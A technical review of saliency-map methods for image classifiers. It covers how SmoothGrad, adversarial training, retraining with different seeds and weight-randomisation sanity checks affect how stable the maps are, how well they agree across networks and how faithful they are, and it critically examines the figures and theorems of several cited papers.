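Adversarial training made the maps sparser, especially on the two datasets of small images. It also made the maps for clean and noisy versions of an image more similar, and the smoothing block increased this similarity further, most clearly on Imagenette. But the error rate on Imagenette rose from 3.7 to 33.4 per cent.

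Relative output stability divides the relative change in the map by the change in the logits. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that adversarial training worsens it and that smoothing restores it. But the smoothed networks score worse than the ordinary ones on all three datasets, and on CIFAR-10 they improve on adversarial training alone by only 0.01. For Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, the paper gives the smoothed network's score as 4.36 in one place and 4.16 in another. The ordinary network scores 4.25, so which of the two is more stable depends on which figure is correct.

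The measure may exaggerate the harm. Adversarial training makes the logits less sensitive to small changes, which reduces the denominator and raises the score even if the maps change no more than before. The formula also divides by the map's own values, many of which are near zero in sparse maps.

The study does not compare the new training with SmoothGrad on the ordinary network, so it does not show whether the training gives more stable maps than averaging the ordinary network's maps. SmoothGrad would not have reduced accuracy.

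Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students with computer vision experience to rate maps of 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, without telling them which network produced each map. The students rated whether each map gave enough information on a five-point scale, and the average was 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with smoothing. When they compared the maps side by side, 58 per cent chose the smoothed network's map as the easiest to understand, 27 per cent chose the adversarially trained network's and 15 per cent chose the ordinary network's.

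The students also rated how much each map made them trust the network's classification. The average ratings were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14, with the lowest going to the most accurate network. Nobody asked them to work out what a network relied on. In the test by Yeh and colleagues, people who tried to do this with SmoothGrad's cleaner maps could only guess.

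## Agreement between retrained networks and dependence on the weights

Training the same classifier twice with different random seeds gives two networks of about the same accuracy. If the aim is to learn which features of the images predict the class, the two networks' saliency maps should agree, because the seed has nothing to do with the images. The maps should still depend on what the networks learned, because a map that is the same for every network, including an untrained one, doesn't explain any of them.

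### Thirty networks and their maps

Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 ResNet18 networks on Imagenette from different random initial weights. The networks' validation accuracies lay between 87.4 and 89.1 per cent, so most users would treat them as interchangeable. For each image, they computed the mean map $\mu$ over the networks and the standard deviation $s_i$ of every pixel's score, and took the ratio of the two vectors' lengths:

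$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|s\|}$$

For the plain gradient, this signal-to-noise ratio averaged 0.59, so the part of the map that varied between networks was 70 per cent larger than the part they shared. If the networks deviate independently from the mean map, the typical cosine similarity between two networks' maps is about $\mathrm{SNR}^2/(1+\mathrm{SNR}^2)$. A ratio of 0.59 gives a similarity of 0.26, where 1 means identical up to scale and 0 means unrelated.

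| Method | CIFAR-10: VGG19 | CIFAR-10: ResNet18 | CIFAR-10: ResNet101 | Imagenette: VGG19 | Imagenette: ResNet18 | Imagenette: ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.436 | 0.555 | 0.435 | 0.585 | 0.589 | 0.444 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.612 | 0.742 | 0.744 | 0.725 | 0.695 | 0.577 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.627 | 0.789 | 0.878 | 0.724 | 0.681 | 0.470 |
| SHAP | 0.252 | 0.365 | 0.308 | 0.418 | 0.386 | 0.327 |
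| Grad-CAM, top layer | 0.816 | 1.593 | 1.373 | 1.370 | 2.363 | 3.171 |

SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs using a rule from game theory. Grad-CAM makes a coarse map from the feature maps of a late convolutional layer, and it was the only method to exceed 1.

The SmoothGrad row is hard to interpret because the paper's wording suggests that Woerl and colleagues applied SmoothGrad to Integrated Gradients, but they may have applied it to the plain gradient. If they used Integrated Gradients, adding noise to the images improved agreement on CIFAR-10 but not on Imagenette, where the ratio for ResNet101 fell from 0.577 to 0.470. If they used the plain gradient, the noise improved agreement in all six cases, and the smallest improvement was from 0.444 to 0.470. They used only 50 images for SmoothGrad, so the smallest differences mean little. Under either interpretation, the maps still vary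 more than they agree.

The ratios are also slightly too high, because averaging 30 completely unrelated maps would still give a ratio of about $1/\sqrt{30}$, or 0.18. SHAP's ratio of 0.252 on VGG19 is not far above that.

Most of the variation seems to come from the course of training and not from the initial weights. When Woerl and colleagues gave a group of ResNet18 networks the same initial weights and varied only the random choices during training, such as the order of the images, the ratio rose from 0.694 to 0.830. Even this small gain overstates the role of the initial weights, since whatever they contribute to all the maps now counts as signal. Let the map shared by all networks have squared length 1, and let $V_{init}$ and $V_{train}$ be the variances from the initial weights and from the rest of training. Then

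$$\frac{1}{V_{init} + V_{train}} = 0.694^2, \qquad \frac{1 + V_{init}}{V_{train}} = 0.830^2$$

The solution is $V_{init} = 0.25$ and $V_{train} = 1.82$, so the initial weights' share is about an eighth. This estimate is rough because the ratio for ordinary ResNet18 networks varied between 0.59 and 0.79, depending on the experiment and the optimiser.

In experiments with small networks on Fashion-MNIST, adding layers lowered the ratio, meaning more disagreement, while widening layers raised it roughly in proportion to the square root of the width. Adding a nonlinearity, either ReLU or max-pooling, lowered it the most. The VGG19 networks for Imagenette used a smooth activation and disagreed about as much as the others, so jumps in the gradient are not the main cause of the disagreement.

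Woerl and colleagues also show an image of a golf ball for which two networks' saliency maps highlight almost entirely different areas. They picked such examples by hand, so the pictures show that large disagreements occur but not how often.

### Averaging over retrained networks

The proposed remedy is to train many networks and average their maps. Averaging the maps of $n$ independently trained networks divides the variation by $\sqrt{n}$, so the ratio rises about 4.5-fold for 20 networks, 5.5-fold for 30 and 7-fold for 50. For ResNet18, averaging 20 networks raises the ratio from 0.59 to 2.6. The expected similarity is 0.26 between the maps of two single networks and 0.87 between the average maps of two separate groups of 20.

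These gains follow from the square-root law. Woerl and colleagues give the figures for 30 and 50 networks, the numbers they used for their average saliency maps. For feature visualisation they used 20 networks, and judged by eye that an image optimised to activate the whole group was cleaner and showed more complete features than one optimised for a single network.

A saliency map averaged over retrained networks has a different use from a map of one network. Suppose two pixels $a$ and $b$ are always equal in the training images and both reveal the class. Half of the networks might learn $f = a$ and the other half $f = b$. Their maps are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both are correct. The average, (0.5, 0.5), is more useful to a researcher who wants to know what predicts the class, because it includes both pixels. But if an auditor wants to know which pixels affect the output of a particular network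 that computes $f = a$, the average gives the wrong value for both.

This is why Woerl and colleagues describe the maps of single networks as sometimes incomplete rather than wrong. They had medical research in mind, where a classifier of tissue images is only a tool for finding which features predict the outcome. Even for that purpose, averaging the maps removes only the variation caused by randomness in training. Errors that all the networks share because of their architecture or training settings remain.

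### Which differences image noise can remove

Retraining 20 networks is expensive, so it would help if noise in the image could do some of the same work. Stein's identity shows when it can. If the scores $f_1$ and $f_2$ of two networks differ by at most $D$ on every noisy image, applying the identity to $f_1 - f_2$ gives

$$\|\nabla f_{1,\sigma}(x) - \nabla f_{2,\sigma}(x)\| \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{D}{\sigma} \approx 0.80\,\frac{D}{\sigma}$$

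The plain gradients have no such limit. For example, two networks could learn the same line with opposite ripples, $f_1 = x + 0.05\sin(100x)$ and $f_2 = x - 0.05\sin(100x)$. At $x = 0$ their gradients are 6 and −4, while SmoothGrad with $\sigma = 0.03$ gives 1.06 and 0.94.

For the networks $f = a$ and $f = b$, however, SmoothGrad returns (1, 0) and (0, 1) at any noise level. The two networks agree on all training images but not on noisy copies, where $a$ and $b$ differ. Adding noise to the images can therefore make saliency maps agree when the networks' functions differ only in fine-scale fluctuations, but not when the networks rely on different features.

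Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, prove a bound on how much a map depends on the training data. They compare two training sets that differ in a single image and ask how much the map's expected distance from a reference map changes. The reference is the average map over all training sets and random choices. If $U$ is their bound for the plain gradient, the bound for SmoothGrad is

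$$U \times \left(\frac{K}{\sigma}\right)^{1/(\beta c + 1)}$$

$K$ depends on the sizes of the network's weight matrices, $\beta$ on how fast the gradient of the training loss changes with the weights, and $c$ on the learning rate. $U$ shrinks as the number of training images grows.

The paper's introduction describes the improvement as a factor of $1/\sigma$, but the exponent makes it weaker. Doubling the noise level lowers the bound by 29 per cent if $\beta c = 1$ and by only 7 per cent if $\beta c = 9$. When $\sigma$ is below $K$, the bound is higher for SmoothGrad than for the plain gradient.

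The theorem also leaves out the variation that Woerl and colleagues measured, because it averages over the random choices in training before comparing the two training sets. If the seed alone determined the map, the stability error would be zero, even though every retrained network would have a different map.

### Experiments with pairs of networks

Ye and Farnia's experiments address the question more directly, because each compares two separately trained networks. In one, they split a million ImageNet photographs in half and trained a ResNet50 on each half. The distance between the two networks' saliency maps fell steadily as the noise level rose.

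That result is weaker than it looks because heavy noise also shrinks the maps. If scores lie between $-B$ and $B$, an exact SmoothGrad map has length at most $0.80B/\sigma$, so the distance between any two such maps goes to zero as $\sigma$ grows.

Their other measures are more informative. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two maps in small windows and equals 1 for identical maps. Top-500 overlap takes the 500 highest-scoring pixels of each map and divides the number in both sets by the number in either, so the scale of the maps has no effect on it. With 15 per cent noise and 100 samples, the results were:

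| Pair of networks | SSIM, plain gradient | SSIM, SmoothGrad | Overlap, plain gradient | Overlap, SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ResNet50s, different training images | 0.163 | 0.227 | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| Two ResNet50s, different training recipes | 0.150 | 0.179 | 0.050 | 0.092 |
| ResNet34 and ResNet50 | 0.141 | 0.180 | 0.053 | 0.112 |
| ResNet50 and Swin-T | 0.095 | 0.140 | 0.025 | 0.068 |
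| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | 0.201 | 0.201 | 0.047 | 0.100 |

Swin-T is a vision transformer, and ConvNeXt-T is a recent convolutional network. SmoothGrad roughly doubled the overlap for most pairs, including those with different architectures. In the first row, the two networks share about 57 of their top 500 pixels with the plain gradient and about 109 with SmoothGrad, but even then almost four fifths differ. Two random maps of 224 × 224 pixels would share about 5.

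Image noise also raised the overlap for Integrated Gradients in the first setting, from 0.085 to 0.163. This seems to conflict with the lack of improvement on Imagenette, if Woerl and colleagues did apply SmoothGrad to Integrated Gradients. Both results could hold for the same maps, because their ratio counts every pixel while the overlap depends only on the top 500.

For Grad-CAM, noise raised the overlap from 0.110 to 0.158 but lowered the structural similarity from 0.872 to 0.846. The similarity is high because these maps are block-like, so maps from two networks can look similar even when their most important pixels differ.

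### Distance from the plain gradient

According to Ye and Farnia, the price of this agreement is a loss of fidelity, which they define as the expected distance between the smoothed map and the plain gradient map of the same network. They prove that for an image with $m$ input values it is at most

$$\Lambda\,\sigma\sqrt{m}$$

where $\Lambda$ depends on the weight matrices and limits how fast the gradient can change. The factor $\sigma\sqrt{m}$ is the typical distance from the image to its noisy copies.

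The bound cannot hold for ReLU networks, because just above the kink of a single ReLU the plain gradient is 1 and SmoothGrad gives about 0.5, however little noise it uses. The distance doesn't have to grow with $\sigma$ just because its upper limit does, but it did grow in the experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Whether that distance is a loss depends on how good the plain gradient is as a standard. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, treat eight explanation methods as answers to the same kind of problem. Each chooses a simple function that imitates the network in some neighbourhood of the input. The methods differ in the neighbourhood and in how they measure the error. For SmoothGrad, the simple function is linear with slopes $v$, the neighbourhood is Gaussian noise, and the error is the squared difference between gradients:

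$$\min_v\; \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\left\|\nabla f(x+\epsilon) - v\right\|^2$$

The solution is the mean gradient, which is the exact SmoothGrad map. As $\sigma$ goes to zero, the neighbourhood shrinks to the image and the solution becomes the plain gradient. This agrees with Yeh and colleagues' result for infidelity that the best map depends on the size of the change.

This view gives the fidelity error a second meaning. Write $g_0$ for the plain gradient at $x$ and $\bar g$ for the exact SmoothGrad map. The plain gradient's error over the noisy neighbourhood is

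$$\mathbb{E}\left\|\nabla f(x+\epsilon) - g_0\right\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\left\|\nabla f(x+\epsilon) - \bar g\right\|^2 + \|\bar g - g_0\|^2$$

The first term on the right is SmoothGrad's error over the neighbourhood, which equals the sum of the VarGrad map. The second is the squared distance between the two maps, which is both SmoothGrad's extra error at the image itself and the plain gradient's extra error over the neighbourhood. For $f(x) = x + 0.05\sin(100x)$ at $x = 0$, with $\sigma = 0.03$, the squared distance is 24.4. At the point itself, the plain gradient's error is 0 and SmoothGrad's is 24.4. Over the neighbourhood, SmoothGrad's error is 12.5 and the plain gradient's is 36.9.

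Han and colleagues also prove that no explanation is best everywhere. Let $d$ be the smallest worst-case error that any function of a given simple type can achieve over all inputs. If a function of that type fits the network well in one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least $d$. For a network that is far from linear, $d$ is large.

In their experiments, which methods did best depended on the test. They explained small neural networks trained on life-expectancy data with 20 features and on credit records with 24. SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best when the test added Gaussian noise to the features, while LIME, Integrated Gradients and three other methods did best when it set features to zero. SmoothGrad and the plain gradient gave similar explanations on these data, so the experiments do not distinguish between them. None of the experiments used images.

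The theory does not determine which neighbourhood a user should care about. Ye and Farnia suggest prioritising fidelity when looking for the cause of a misclassification and stability when learning about the data. That is sensible, but someone investigating a mistake also wants to know which visible change would have corrected it. The plain gradient can be a poor guide to visible changes when it varies sharply between nearby images. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that an explanation at a single point reveals nothing definite about a classifier unless the user also knows that the classifier is simple or that the explanation is stable nearby. By that standard, matching the plain gradient is of little use without evidence of how far from the image the gradient still holds.

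### Noise around one set of weights

NoiseGrad averages maps over noisy copies of a single trained network, so it is not a substitute for retraining. If a network computes $w_a a + w_b b$ with weights (1, 0), multiplicative noise keeps the zero weight at zero. Every noisy copy then has weights $(\eta, 0)$, and the average map is (1, 0). A second network trained to rely on $b$ would get the map (0, 1), so NoiseGrad does not reduce the disagreement between the two networks.

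In general, suppose a user trains $R$ networks and draws $M$ noisy copies of each. Let $V_{seed}$ be the variance of the exact NoiseGrad score of a pixel between trained networks, and $V_{noise}$ the average variance between noisy copies of the same network. The variance of the overall average is

$$\frac{V_{seed}}{R} + \frac{V_{noise}}{RM}$$

With one trained network, $R = 1$, and adding more noisy copies does not reduce the first term. The same formula holds for SmoothGrad, with noisy images in place of noisy networks.

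NoiseGrad maps could still agree better across retrained networks than plain gradient maps do. If two networks differ mainly in which units are on for an image, weight noise evens out some of those differences, which makes $V_{seed}$ smaller than the variance of the plain gradients. Bykov and colleagues did not compare maps across seeds, and neither Woerl and colleagues nor Ye and Farnia included NoiseGrad or FusionGrad. Repeating the experiment with 30 networks for all three noise schemes would show how much smaller $V_{seed}$ is, provided that each scheme averages enough samples to keep $V_{noise}/M$ small.

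### Replacing the learned weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) test the second requirement, that a map depend on what the network learned. They compute a map, replace the network's learned weights with random ones and compute the map again. If the two maps are similar, the method is insensitive to the weights and cannot help debug the network.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" includes a cascading test that randomises a network's layers in turn, from the output down to the input. For Inception v3 on ImageNet, this took 17 steps, with a new map after each. Another version of the test randomises one layer at a time and leaves the rest trained. The paper compares maps by structural similarity, by the similarity of their edge directions, and by rank correlation, computed both with signs and with absolute values.

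The plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed markedly and passed the test. Guided Backpropagation hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The rank correlation of its signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but its absolute values still showed the outline of the bird in the photograph. The method multiplies gradients by the image, so the image remains visible even when the gradients are random.

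SmoothGrad also passes, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, but its map does not dissolve into pure noise. It turns into a noisy edge detector.

A simplified version of an example by Adebayo and colleagues suggests why. They analyse an untrained network that slides one small filter over the image, applies a ReLU and sums the results. For a single row of pixels and a filter that compares neighbours, the score is $\sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i - x_{i+1})$, and the derivative for pixel $i$ is

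$$\mathbf{1}\{x_i > x_{i+1}\} - \mathbf{1}\{x_{i-1} > x_i\}$$

In an area of faint texture, the gradient is −1, 0 or 1 depending on tiny differences in brightness, so the plain gradient map is speckled. With noise of $\sigma = 0.15$, each brightness comparison there is almost equally likely to go either way, and the two averages cancel. At an edge where the brightness drops from 0.8 to 0.2, SmoothGrad gives 0.50 on the bright side and −0.50 on the dark side. SmoothGrad therefore removes the speckle and keeps the edge even though the filter is untrained.

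An outline in a SmoothGrad map is therefore weak evidence about what the network learned. A useful check is to compute the same map for a randomised network and look for features that appear only in the trained network's map.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks reached over 95 per cent accuracy on the training images by memorising them but did no better than chance on new ones. Both their plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps differed substantially from those of normally trained networks, so SmoothGrad's maps depend on the learned relation between images and labels as well as on the weights.

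### NoiseGrad and FusionGrad under the same test

Bykov and colleagues ran the weight-randomisation test on all three noise schemes. They report that the rank correlation between the maps of trained and randomised networks was slightly higher for NoiseGrad and FusionGrad than for SmoothGrad, but give no figures. They counted any correlation other than 1 as a positive result, which is very lenient, since even 0.9 would qualify.

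They attribute the difference to the multiplicative noise on the weights. The link is not obvious, because each network's noisy copies stay close to its own weights, whether trained or random. One possible link is the positive term that weight noise adds to the score of every bright pixel, whatever the sign of its weight. This term follows the image's brightness, so trained and randomised networks share it. But it is small, about 3 per cent of the main term for a ReLU on its kink with 27 inputs of similar size and $\sigma = 0.2$.

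Sampling error could also produce the difference. Suppose the exact maps of the trained and the randomised network have a correlation of 0.2 because both contain edges. If sampling error makes up 30 per cent of the variance of each map, the measured correlation is $0.2 \times 0.7$, or 0.14. If it makes up 10 per cent, the measured correlation is 0.18. A method that averages away more of its sampling error would then look less dependent on the weights even if it were not. Computing each map twice with fresh noise would show how much of the difference comes from sampling error.

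### Criticism of the test

The same problem affects comparisons between the original network and the randomised one. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights make a network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier, and notes that this depends on how the weights are drawn. Part of the large change in the plain gradient map may therefore come from added noise in the randomised network's map. SmoothGrad would remove some of that noise, so its results are hard to compare with the plain gradient's.

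*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the outcome also depends on the images. Its images contain two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and one network is trained to recognise the digit and another to recognise the shape. On these images, Guided Backpropagation passed the test as well as the plain gradient did. Both methods highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps looked clearly different from those of a random network. In an ordinary photograph of one bird, an outline of the bird could come from the trained weights or from the image alone, so a method that responds to the weights can still fail the original test. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticises the cascading version of the test.

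Passing the randomisation test proves little by itself. A program that used the weights to seed a random number generator and output the result as a map would pass perfectly, because any change in the weights would give an unrelated map. That program would fail the comparison between retrained networks, but a method that gave the same map for every network would pass it. The two tests are therefore most useful together, on the same images and with the same measure of similarity. For SmoothGrad, the overlap of 0.122 between two trained ResNet50s would be much more informative alongside the overlap between a trained and a randomised one. Ye and Farnia leave the effect of the noise level on the randomisation test to future work.
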